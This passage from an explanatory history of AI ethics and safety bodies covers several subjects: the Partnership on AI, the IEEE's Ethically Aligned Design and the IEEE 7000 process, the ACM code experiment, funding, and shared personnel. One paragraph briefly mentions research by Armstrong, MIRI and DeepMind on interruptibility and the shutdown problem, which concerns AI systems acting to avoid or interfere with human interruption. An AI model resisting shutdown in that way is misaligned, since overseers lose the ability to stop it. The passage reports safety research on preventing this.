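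Ochigame says that the Partnership responded to criticism with a "meek concession", adding that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention without a hearing. The version he describes as final seems to be the one published in 2019, because his quotations match the Partnership's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), almost word for word. He does not mention that the release also includes an option for policymakers to not use the scores at all in decisions to incarcerate. Koepke praised the report in the same release and said that, as far as Upturn knew, no jurisdiction was close to meeting the report's requirements.

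The report still did less than Ochigame wanted, because it left open the possibility that some scores could be acceptable. Four days later Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that promoted pretrial scores, welcomed the report and agreed with its principles in a *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). Some members of the Partnership had feared that officials would respond by writing standards that were easy to meet.

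It is also hard to tell which companies supported the report. The Partnership meets under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to attribute remarks to the people who made them. According to Quartz's *Major tech companies want to remain anonymous*, Microsoft was the only founding company to back the report publicly, through a quotation from one of its researchers. Google, DeepMind and IBM declined to explain their silence. BloombergQuint's headline, *Major Tech Firms Come Out Against Police Use of AI Algorithms*, credited the companies with the report's position, although the Partnership had warned readers not to attribute the report to any one member. The headline also referred to police, but the report was mainly about courts.

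Ochigame argued that the companies could criticise pretrial scores without hurting their business, because none of the major firms in the Partnership sold them. Facial recognition was a much larger market, and several of these firms competed in it.

SB 10 never took effect. The bail-bond industry paid for a campaign to put it to a referendum, and Californians rejected it in November 2020.

### Access Now's resignation

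Access Now, an international digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil-society groups regularly.

Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that makes mass surveillance possible, and thought the Partnership would never support one. Access Now based its position on human rights, which in its view rule out some uses of AI entirely. Many of the Partnership's members preferred to weigh benefits against risks, which leaves more room for conditions and technical fixes.

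Lyons told VentureBeat (2020) that changing an industry took time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, as evidence of progress. She also thought the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced how companies handled it internally, but would not name all those involved. The Partnership had published a guide to facial recognition without taking a position on its use. Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where doing so would do the most good.

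Her explanation is reasonable in principle, but the Partnership's choice of when to take a position counts against it. The Partnership suggested that governments might stop using risk scores, which its founders did not sell for bail decisions, but stayed neutral on facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft did sell. These two cases do not prove a pattern. Members were divided over facial recognition, with the ACLU and EFF campaigning for bans, but they had also been divided over risk scores.

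Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during some of the largest protests in the country's history. The protests are a more obvious explanation for this than the Partnership's meetings.

The Partnership has better evidence of practical work. Its ABOUT ML project, begun in 2019, sets out what developers should record about a machine-learning system, including its purpose and the source of its data. Such records help buyers spot unsuitable tools. The AI Incident Database, launched in November 2020, collects reports of harm from AI so that developers can learn from earlier failures. It draws on news reports, so it does not depend on companies admitting their mistakes. An independent non-profit took it over in 2022.

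The Partnership also built SafeLife for AI safety researchers, as described in its *Research, Publications & Initiatives*. SafeLife is a simulated world that tests whether an agent can do its job without causing side effects, which are one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

All of these are useful, but a company can ignore them without penalty. The 2025 annual report has somewhat better evidence of companies taking part than Lyons's unnamed examples. By then 18 supporters of the Partnership's guidelines on AI-generated media, including Google, had submitted case studies, though each was reporting on itself.

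Rebecca Finlay, who took over from Lyons in early 2021, was more positive about 2020 than Access Now had been. She wrote in the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* that its "successes in consensus-building" stood out. The partner list in the 2025 report still includes the ACLU, AI Now and the MIT Media Lab, but not EFF, Human Rights Watch or Baidu.

### Ethics bodies inside the companies

DeepMind and Google also set up their own ethics bodies, over which they had more control. In October 2017 DeepMind launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit led by Verity Harding, who was also the Partnership's treasurer, and Sean Legassick. The unit studied subjects such as fairness, economic effects and the management of AI risk, and outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom, advised it on its research. It could commission and publish studies, but DeepMind did not publicly give it the power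 to stop or change a product.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to a separate ethics board. DeepMind did not publish the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge what it did.

Google announced an external council on 26 March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on difficult questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

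Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met. The Intercept attributes the cancellation to the backlash over James. The council's advice would not have bound Google, which had chosen the members and could dismiss them all at once.

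## The IEEE Global Initiative and other professional societies

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society with more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries. It holds conferences, publishes journals and maintains about 1,900 technical standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. In 2016 its standards arm started the IEEE Global Initiative, whose volunteers wrote a long set of guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and proposed a series of standards on AI ethics. Like the advisers Google dismissed, they could not compel companies to act.

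Use of any IEEE standard is "wholly voluntary", according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of one of the ethics standards. A voluntary standard can still become hard to avoid. A customer may write it into a contract, so that a supplier who ignores it is in breach. A government may buy only products that meet it. Legislators may cite it in a law instead of working out the technical details themselves.

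The Wi-Fi standard needed little help from contracts or laws, because a laptop that ignored it could not connect to other people's networks and few people would buy it. Ethics standards depend on contracts and laws much more, because a hiring program that ignores an ethics standard may work just as well for the employer.

### The AAAI panel's reassurance

AI researchers had considered the dangers of their work several years earlier. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers on the field's long-term future. AAAI asked the panel to examine the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties. Its three groups covered long-term fears, short-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of emails and calls, the panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, eight years before the Future of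 Life Institute's conference there.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of human control over AI. The long-term group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report did not give those reasons in any detail.

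The panel still wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Its other groups discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes damage, what happens when machines appear to care about people, and how criminals might use AI in computer viruses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined this criminal use nine years later.

Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found outsiders' warnings too alarmist. Five years later, he said, many researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were at last learning to see. This suggests that the earlier calm depended partly on slow progress, which Horvitz and Selman said researchers themselves found somewhat disappointing. The panel also led to a longer project,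 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, as Horvitz (2014) explained in a memo of that name.

### Three versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*

The IEEE began informal discussions in late 2015 and launched its initiative in April 2016. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017), a presentation by a director of the standards arm, says the IEEE wanted to get beyond both fear and uncritical admiration of the technology, and to show that attention to ethics would help innovation. The second reason made the project easier for companies to support. Eileen Lach, then the IEEE's general counsel, was among those who pushed for the initiative inside the society.

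The roboticist Alan Winfield agreed to co-chair the committee on general principles. Winfield (2016) explained in a blog post, also called *Ethically Aligned Design*, that most earlier efforts had been national and that he valued the IEEE's international reach. He wrote on Robohub that the volunteers did most of their work by phone, to a very demanding timetable.

| Version | Date | People involved | Contents | Comments received |
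|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | December 2016 | over 100 | 8 sections | over 200 pages |
| Version 2 | December 2017 | over 250 | 13 sections | over 300 pages |
| First edition | March 2019 | over 1,000 | 11 chapters | – |

Each section of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) came from a separate committee. The committee on autonomous weapons wanted meaningful human control and records that would show who was responsible for an attack. The committee on very capable AI, chaired by people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, warned that adding safety to such systems after building them might be difficult. Other committees covered personal data, law, economics and methods of design.

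The volunteers called their proposals "candidate recommendations" and asked for comments by March 2017. Campaign groups could take part, and Privacy International did. For version 2 the initiative recruited new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, and added five sections. The organisers published the replies to that version unedited in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*. This process gave the public an earlier say than it had on the Asilomar Principles. But the IEEE did not promise to accept the comments, and few people outside the field had time to read hundreds of pages.

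The final document, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, contains recommendations without the word "candidate". It has eight general principles:

- Human rights: systems should respect and protect them.
- Well-being: developers should treat it as a main measure of success.
- Data agency: people should be able to control their data and identity.
- Effectiveness: makers and operators should provide evidence that a system works.
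- Transparency: it should always be possible to discover the basis of a decision.
- Accountability: a system should provide a clear rationale for every decision.
- Awareness of misuse: makers should guard against all potential misuses.
- Competence: makers should specify the skills that operators need, and operators should have them.

The 2016 version of *Ethically Aligned Design* had only four principles, on human rights, responsibility, transparency and misuse. Effectiveness and competence are valuable additions, because a transparent system can still be useless, or dangerous when untrained people use it. Some of the wording is too strong to apply literally. Nobody can foresee every misuse, and engineers in 2019 often could not explain why a deep-learning system had made a particular decision.

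The first edition left out the chapters on autonomous weapons, very capable AI and extended reality, which mixes virtual and physical surroundings. The IEEE attributed this to timing, though its reviewers had also considered whether each chapter was mature, fitted the society's policies, or might compromise the IEEE's neutrality in fields it could enter later. Autonomous weapons and very capable AI were among the most contentious subjects, but extended reality was not, which makes the IEEE's explanation more believable. The edition mostly concerned systems that already existed or soon would.

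The Standards Association's governors endorsed the document but offered it only for "consideration and guidance", and a disclaimer attributes the document's opinions to its authors. The Institute (2019), the IEEE's own magazine, wrote that "thousands of experts" had given feedback, whereas the governors' resolution refers to hundreds of comments.

### From guidelines to standards

The initiative also proposed formal standards, numbered from 7000. A "P" before the number marks a project still in development. By 2019 there were fourteen, P7000 to P7013, each with its own working group that anyone could join free of charge, according to the IEEE.

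Many of them dealt with one kind of problem each. IEEE background notes describe P7001 as a standard for transparency, which might involve fitting a driverless car with a recorder like an aircraft's. P7003 was to help developers find and reduce bias in algorithms. P7009 covered machines that fail safely, including ways to test and rate how well they do so. Others covered facial analysis, pupils' and employees' data, and the trustworthiness of news sources. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) also lists a later project on machines that imitate empathy.

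IEEE 7000 is broader and sets out a process for building ethical concerns into almost any system, without specifying what the finished product must do. Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of its working group, and Winkler explain the steps in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). A hiring tool shows how the steps work.

### A hiring tool under IEEE 7000

Suppose a chain of shops wants software to rank job applications. The team first describes how the shops will use the software and identifies the stakeholders, everyone with an interest in the result. Stakeholders include applicants, recruiters and store managers, and perhaps people who will not apply because they expect a machine to reject them. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the process but is not solely responsible for the ethics.

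The team and representatives of these groups then answer three questions drawn from moral philosophy:

1. What good and harm would the tool do if it came into wide use? An applicant might point out that if every shop bought it, one quirk could shut her out of the whole trade.
2. How would it affect people's character over time? Recruiters might lose the habit of judging for themselves.
3. Which principles does the team think society must keep? One member might insist that a person read every application before rejecting it.

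A team working in a culture with a distinct ethical tradition can add a fourth question from that tradition.

There can be many answers. In three case studies, each participant named 16 to 19 values on average. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna found 54 ways it might harm something people valued and 63 ways it might help. The hiring team would therefore group its answers around core values such as fairness, privacy and speed. It would also check the groups against law and philosophy, since the participants may have overlooked something, such as discrimination against disabled applicants.

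Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They consider, among other things, whether the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and whether the company's leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They also consider existing laws and ethical guidelines. In this case they put fairness above speed.

The team must then turn fairness into requirements it can test. For example, it might require the tool to shortlist qualified women and qualified men at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart. In a trial with 200 qualified women and 300 qualified men, the tool shortlists 120 women (60 percent) and 210 men (70 percent), so it fails. The engineers find that the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, remove that penalty and repeat the trial.

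Some requirements concern staff rather than software. If the chain lets rejected applicants ask for a human review, and 50 do so each month, 20-minute reviews would take about 17 hours a month. Unless managers provide that time, few applicants will get a proper review. Throughout the project, the team records how each value led to a requirement and then to a feature, so that others can trace its decisions.

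In this example, the process left some decisions to the team. The team chose the limit of 5 points, and with a limit of 12 the first version would have passed. It also had to decide who counted as qualified, perhaps by relying on recruiters whose own judgements were biased. The arrest records used to produce courtroom risk scores have the same weakness.

### Recognition and use

The IEEE authorised work on the IEEE 7000 standard on 30 June 2016 and published it on 15 September 2021 (IEEE, 2021). In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued it as an international standard. Denmark's standards body adopted the ISO/IEC/IEEE text, and NATO includes IEEE 7000 in a reference list of standards. The IEEE version is free to download.

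These are signs of official recognition, but they do not show how many companies follow the process. Spiekermann and Winkler's case studies are better evidence that teams can carry it out, though students did some of that work and the authors had helped write the standard. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) still classes the IEEE 7000 series as voluntary in a comparison of AI ethics frameworks.

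### An experiment on the ACM's code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) took a more traditional approach, with a code of ethics for its members. It adopted the code in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. Under the 2018 version, members should take extraordinary care to identify and reduce the risks of machine-learning systems. The ACM can discipline members who break the code, but software developers don't have to be members.

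The ACM intends the code "to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined becoming lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told 90 participants, chosen at random, that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that its culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

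All the participants then considered 11 situations, mostly based on questions from a programmers' forum, news stories and an earlier study. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who saw the code chose staying late, as did 47 of the 56 who did not see it, or 84 percent of each group. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

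This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A study with groups of this size can miss a moderate effect. On a question about collecting users' data, 59 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the second option, compared with 46 percent of the others, and chance could explain the gap. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants reported what they would do, without pressure from a manager or a deadline. Studies in other fields have produced mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

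Later writers have sometimes overstated the finding. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) says the experiment argued that the code had no impact on work practices, but the experiment did not measure this. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, was more careful. He told NC State (2018) that keeping a code up to date was "an admirable thing", but that his team had been unable to find any effect on decisions.

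Two other results deserve more attention. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had a code, and a code cannot guide people who don't know it exists. The researchers also asked whether participants would write software to cheat a test, as Volkswagen's engineers did on emissions checks. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would, and those who did not mention it were significantly more willing. Students who follow such news may be more scrupulous anyway, but teachers could easily test whether discussing these cases makes a difference.

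### The case for a process

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports that codes like the ACM's often lack practical guidance, which leaves room for ethics washing. A process standard such as IEEE 7000 gives teams more practical guidance. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a study of three Finnish healthcare start-ups whose staff sometimes had ethical concerns but no clear way to act on them. Under IEEE 7000, they would have had meetings to raise such concerns and a register to record them.

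Process standards have their own weaknesses, starting with who writes them. The IEEE does not pay its volunteers, and IEEE 7000 took five years to develop. That favours academics and people whose employers will pay for their time, and large companies can most easily afford to. The published standard lists 43 members of the working group and 77 members of the group that voted on the text, with 18 people on both lists. It does not name their employers, so readers cannot easily tell how much influence companies had. But engineers from industry know what a team can realistically test, and companies are more likely to use a standard they helped to write.

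The IEEE does not check that its standards are accurate or their judgements sound, and warns that complying with a standard does not amount to complying with the law. A company could also complete every step with hand-picked stakeholders and undemanding tests. An outside auditor could confirm that the company had held the meetings, but would find it harder to judge the product. The earlier article *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) itself acknowledges how difficult it is to measure how ethical a system is. The IEEE has begun a certification programme for transparency, accountability and bias, and buyers could ask for that certification.

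Spiekermann and Winkler argue that a process still has an advantage over a list of principles, because lists can make people overlook what matters in a particular place. In Vienna, students assessed a system that tracks older customers inside a clothes shop. One group had read a list of principles and named privacy as the main issue. Another group talked to the customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location in return. Two groups of students are weak evidence, and a shop has a commercial interest in the second answer. Under IEEE 7000 the company must consider laws and existing guidelines when it ranks values, which should move privacy back up the ranking but doesn't protect values that no law or guideline covers.

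## Who paid, and which people and members the organisations shared

Unpaid volunteers wrote most of the IEEE's guidelines, while MIRI relied on gifts and the Partnership on AI relied at first on funding from its founding companies. The eight organisations published very different financial accounts, so the table gives a year's spending where that figure is available and otherwise the largest known grant or gift. Many grants cover several years, so these amounts are not directly comparable.

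| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Main funders to 2019 | Largest known yearly spending, grant or gift | Staff | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Charity | Open Philanthropy, Peter Thiel, cryptocurrency donors | Spending: $6 million (2019) | 7 research fellows in 2016; total unknown | Mathematics of controlling advanced AI |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Part of Oxford University | Open Philanthropy, Martin School, Amlin | Grant: up to £13.3 million over three years (2018) | About 40 at its peak | *Superintelligence*; research on AI governance |
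| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Charity | Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy | Gift: $10 million (2015) | Volunteers only in 2015; later number unknown | Open letters, grants, Asilomar Principles |
| Open Philanthropy | 2014 | Grant-maker, independent from 2017 | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | Running costs unknown; largest AI grant it made: $55 million over five years (2019) | Unknown | Grants |
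| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Charity with company and non-profit members | Founding companies | Spending: $7.2 million (2019) | Unknown | Reports and guidelines |
| IEEE Global Initiative | 2016 | Programme of a professional society | The IEEE; amounts unknown | Unknown | Over 1,000 contributors by 2019; paid staff unknown | *Ethically Aligned Design*; proposals for standards |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | Part of New York University | Luminate, MacArthur Foundation, technology companies | Grant: $1.5 million over 44 months (2017) | Unknown | Yearly reports; algorithmic impact assessments |
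| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | 2017 | Pooled fund with two university hosts | Reid Hoffman, Luminate, Knight Foundation | Gifts: $10 million each from Hoffman and Luminate (2017) | One director; otherwise unknown | Grants and research |

An organisation may spend much less than it is granted. The Oxford institute, for example, left much of its £13.3 million unspent. The resources behind the IEEE's Global Initiative are even harder to estimate. IEEE (2018) describes it as a programme of the society's standards arm, supervised by that arm's board. Volunteers' time was probably its largest resource, and would not appear in the society's accounts.

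### Counting the money in AI safety

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by Sebastian Farquhar, appeared on an effective altruism website. It estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit safety programmes, and MIRI's budget alone was as large as the whole field's in 2014.

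Farquhar counted organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If this was only part of an organisation's work, he estimated the share from its projects. He tried to count money in the year people did the work, whatever the date of the grant. For example, the Future of Life Institute chose its first grant winners in 2015, but universities are slow to pass money on, so he assigned none of the grant money to 2015, 37 percent to 2016, 31 percent to 2017 and the rest to later years.

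Farquhar assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads. At that rate, the three or four full-time safety researchers he thought DeepMind had at the end of 2016 would cost $900,000 to $1.2 million over a full year. This method can make the field seem to grow faster than it did. If a researcher who costs a charity $30,000 a year moves to OpenAI, the total rises by $270,000, even though the number of researchers in the field stays the same. Farquhar acknowledged this problem, but added that the same researcher might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind.

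He left out computer scientists who worked on checking, auditing or explaining software for other reasons, and everyone working on near-term AI policy. The totals therefore describe a community that called its work AI safety, and are a poor measure of how much the world spent on making AI safe. He called the 2017 forecast "a very loose guess", and it omitted a centre that the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning.

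Spending figures for 2018 and 2019 exist for several organisations, but they do not continue Farquhar's series. Three of these organisations are small groups not mentioned above. Ought, in San Francisco, studied how to break hard questions into pieces that people could check. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute worked on several kinds of disaster, and AI Impacts, in Berkeley, studied when advanced AI might arrive.

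| Organisation | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $3.75 million | $6 million |
| Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | $1.45 million | $2 million |
| Ought | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $140,000 | $250,000 |
| AI Impacts | Unknown | $316,000 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | £789,000 (2017–18) | £801,000 (2018–19) |

The first four organisations in the table together spent $5.84 million in 2018 and $9.25 million in 2019, an increase of 58 percent. The table omits the Future of Humanity Institute and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, so the whole field must have spent considerably more.

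### Why AI ethics has no such total

No equivalent total exists for AI ethics, partly because nobody agrees on what to include. Donors to AI safety belonged to a fairly small community and wanted to know where more money would do the most good. Most of the people they paid also called their work AI safety. Work on AI ethics was spread among journalists, lawyers, sociologists, statisticians and campaigners, many of whom used other names for it. A count of projects labelled "AI ethics" would probably miss ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Anyone making a broader count would have to decide how much to include of the ACLU's budget, or of a bank's spending on complying with discrimination law.

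Not all support came as grants. Google and Microsoft employed AI Now's two founders while they built the institute. Adding up budgets would count some money twice, such as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's grant to AI Now, which would appear in both their accounts.

According to the available figures, the Partnership on AI, which worked on both safety and ethics, spent more in 2019 than MIRI, a safety organisation, so safety organisations were not always richer.

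### Donors, companies and university offices

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had funded MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, Russell's centre, OpenAI and CSET. Its general support grants came to about 43 percent of MIRI's 2019 spending, a smaller share than expected because MIRI spent more than planned.

Organisations that share funders can also lose their funding at the same time. In early 2017 Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" at the end of 2018, when money for the Future of Life Institute's grant winners and for the Oxford institute was due to run out. Open Philanthropy's large award removed that danger for Oxford.

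Reserves give a charity time to find another donor if one leaves. At the end of 2019 MIRI had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges, enough for 16 months at its planned rate of spending. Russell's centre had enough for 26 months and Ought for less than nine. Donors often dislike large reserves because the money sits unused and a charity that has plenty can ignore them, but that independence is a good reason for a charity to hold reserves. Open Philanthropy has sometimes limited its funding to about half of what a charity needed, which reduces dependence but can leave good work unfunded.

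Relying on companies differs from relying on other funders because a company may sell the product being studied. AI Now later stopped taking company money, which the Partnership on AI could not do without becoming a different kind of organisation.

University administrators can stop an institute's work even when it has plenty of money. The Future of Humanity Institute had a generous donor but could not hire without Oxford's permission. Unlike a charity that can approach other donors after losing one, an institute cannot ask a second university to approve its contracts. It can leave the university, as Oxford's AI governance team did in 2021, but it then loses the university's name and some of the university's protection from donors.

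### Company money in computer science departments

Some companies also pay individual academics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) tried to measure how common this was. Mohamed Abdalla was a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto and had interned at Google. His brother Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School. They presented the final version at a conference in May 2021.

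The brothers listed 267 research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They classed anyone with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020 as working on AI ethics.

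| Professors | Number | Had received company funding, among those with known sources | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% |
| With an AI ethics paper | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% |

When the brothers also counted past jobs, internships, consultancy and support during doctoral or postdoctoral work, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories (97 percent) had a link to one of the companies. Those 32 were 65 percent of all 49 researchers.

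They also looked at 17 commentary articles on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that 10 had at least one author with such a link. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with present or recent ties to the companies. The exception was about finance and featured the heads of AI at four large banks.

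Abdalla and Abdalla compared these findings with the history of tobacco. In 1954 American cigarette companies set up a body to fund independent research on smoking and health. By 1986 it claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the work was good, but most of it was unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive, and the industry paid for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. A funder can distort a field even if every scientist it pays is honest, because it chooses which questions get answered.

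The brothers did not claim that technology companies meant to do the same. Lawsuits had exposed the tobacco companies' private documents, and researchers had no comparable collection from technology companies. The brothers argued that academics would adapt their plans to likely funders whether or not anyone intended it.

The 58 percent figure counts anyone who had ever received money from Big Tech, though the brothers wrote that most AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". They had no funding information for 16 of the 49 ethics researchers. The true share would be 39 percent if none of those 16 had taken company money, and 71 percent if all of them had. The rate was also 58 percent among AI researchers in general, so the study gives no sign that companies sought out ethicists in particular. The brothers acknowledged that the four universities are also among the richest and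 best connected.

A more serious gap is that the study did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. It shows that many academics had a possible conflict of interest, but not that the money changed their conclusions.

Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reported that the paper divided its readers. Some researchers welcomed the comparison with tobacco, while another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". After the first version appeared, leaked documents showed that Google had told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" in work on its technology. This is direct evidence of pressure on employees, but employees are easier to control than professors with grants.

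### Does philanthropy raise the same worry?

The brothers' argument applies to any funder whose money researchers need. Google used a version of it when the Campaign for Accountability criticised the company's funding of academics. Google questioned the group's work because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

The worry is weaker for Open Philanthropy in one respect. Google may lose business if research leads to a ban on one of its products, but Tuna and Moskovitz had no obvious product to protect when they began funding AI safety. This difference narrowed when Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic.

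But a donor can be as attached to a theory as a company is to a product. Someone who believes that advanced AI may end humanity will tend to fund people who find the idea plausible, and those people will train others. Researchers who want company money can choose among several rivals, and many can also apply to governments. In the late 2010s, someone who wanted to study existential risk from AI full-time had far fewer options. So the worry about funders' influence is stronger for AI safety, even though the donor's financial motive was weaker.

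Open Philanthropy published its reviewers' unfavourable verdict on MIRI's papers and still funded the institute, so it did not simply reward agreement. But those reviewers mostly disputed MIRI's methods, and several already worked on AI safety, so this is weaker evidence that the foundation would support someone who thought the danger was imaginary.

Some of the brothers' proposals would apply to donors as well as companies. They wanted every researcher to publish a complete list of past and present funders. Mohamed Abdalla also suggested a central body to manage industry money for leading universities, so that a company could pay for research without choosing who did it. He doubted this would happen. He told Williams that whoever stopped taking the money first would probably lose out to better-funded colleagues who kept taking it. The Future of Life Institute, which had also received money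 from very rich donors, interviewed him at length about the study for its podcast.

### Shared members, donors and staff

Some of the organisations were connected by membership as well as money. The Future of Humanity Institute joined the Partnership on AI alongside Cambridge's Leverhulme centre and Data & Society. The institute planned to concentrate on the Partnership's work on safety-critical AI and left fairness and transparency to others. Safety researchers and civil-rights groups could therefore belong to the same organisation but work on separate projects.

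Stuart Armstrong of Oxford also collaborated with DeepMind on "interruptibility", according to the Future of Life Institute's guest list for the Asilomar meeting (2017). They aimed to build a learning system that would not act to avoid or interfere with human interruption. MIRI had already used Armstrong's idea of utility indifference in its work on the shutdown problem. Within about seven years, the Oxford institute, MIRI and DeepMind had all worked on this line of research, helped by Armstrong's work with all three.

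The IEEE's committees also drew on this small group. The first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, by Winfield and over a hundred others, names the members of each committee in December 2016. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, and Richard Mallah co-chaired the one on very capable AI. Mallah worked for Cambridge Semantics, a software company, and was also director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute. The other four members were:

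- Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute
- Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and an adviser to Open Philanthropy
- Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2009
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

This committee warned that it might be hard to add safety to a powerful system later. Some of the same people had already raised such concerns at MIRI and Oxford, so the warning was not an independent second opinion.

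Mallah also chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, whose members included Stuart Russell and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, by then interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI. Tim Hwang, then a fellow of Data & Society and soon to direct the MIT and Harvard fund, sat on the committee on design methods. Other committee members came from the Cambridge centres.

These positions did not give the safety organisations control over the IEEE's document. The Future of Life Institute (2019) still listed Bourgon as a co-chair in January 2019, but two months later the IEEE published the first edition without the chapters on very capable AI and autonomous weapons.

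Jaan Tallinn had more roles in these organisations than almost anyone else. He donated to MIRI and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. By 2016 he was also on the IEEE committee on building human values into machines, with Bourgon and the Leverhulme centre's director, Stephen Cave. In 2021 he invested in Anthropic. His money helped to start organisations that universities and companies might have ignored. As a result, when several organisations supported the same cause, this may partly have reflected one donor's judgement.

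Staff also moved between organisations. Farquhar reported that several key researchers left MIRI and academic groups, including the Oxford institute, for DeepMind and OpenAI, but he did not name them. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, joined DeepMind's safety team. Meredith Whittaker left Google and stayed with AI Now.

The charities lost experienced people but gained contacts inside the laboratories they hoped to influence. Farquhar thought that if technical research settled into a few large teams, they might find it easier to keep talking to one another. But he also thought that researchers with enough colleagues nearby would have less reason to work with outsiders.

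## The dispute over present harms and future risks

The organisations shared some donors, members and staff, but people in the two fields argued publicly about which problems deserved attention. In 2016, a year before she co-founded AI Now, Kate Crawford wrote an essay for *The New York Times* called "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She complained that warnings from Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars and "spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as sexism and racism in the programs that sort and judge people. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes the passage as typical of a backlash that followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

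### The case for present harms

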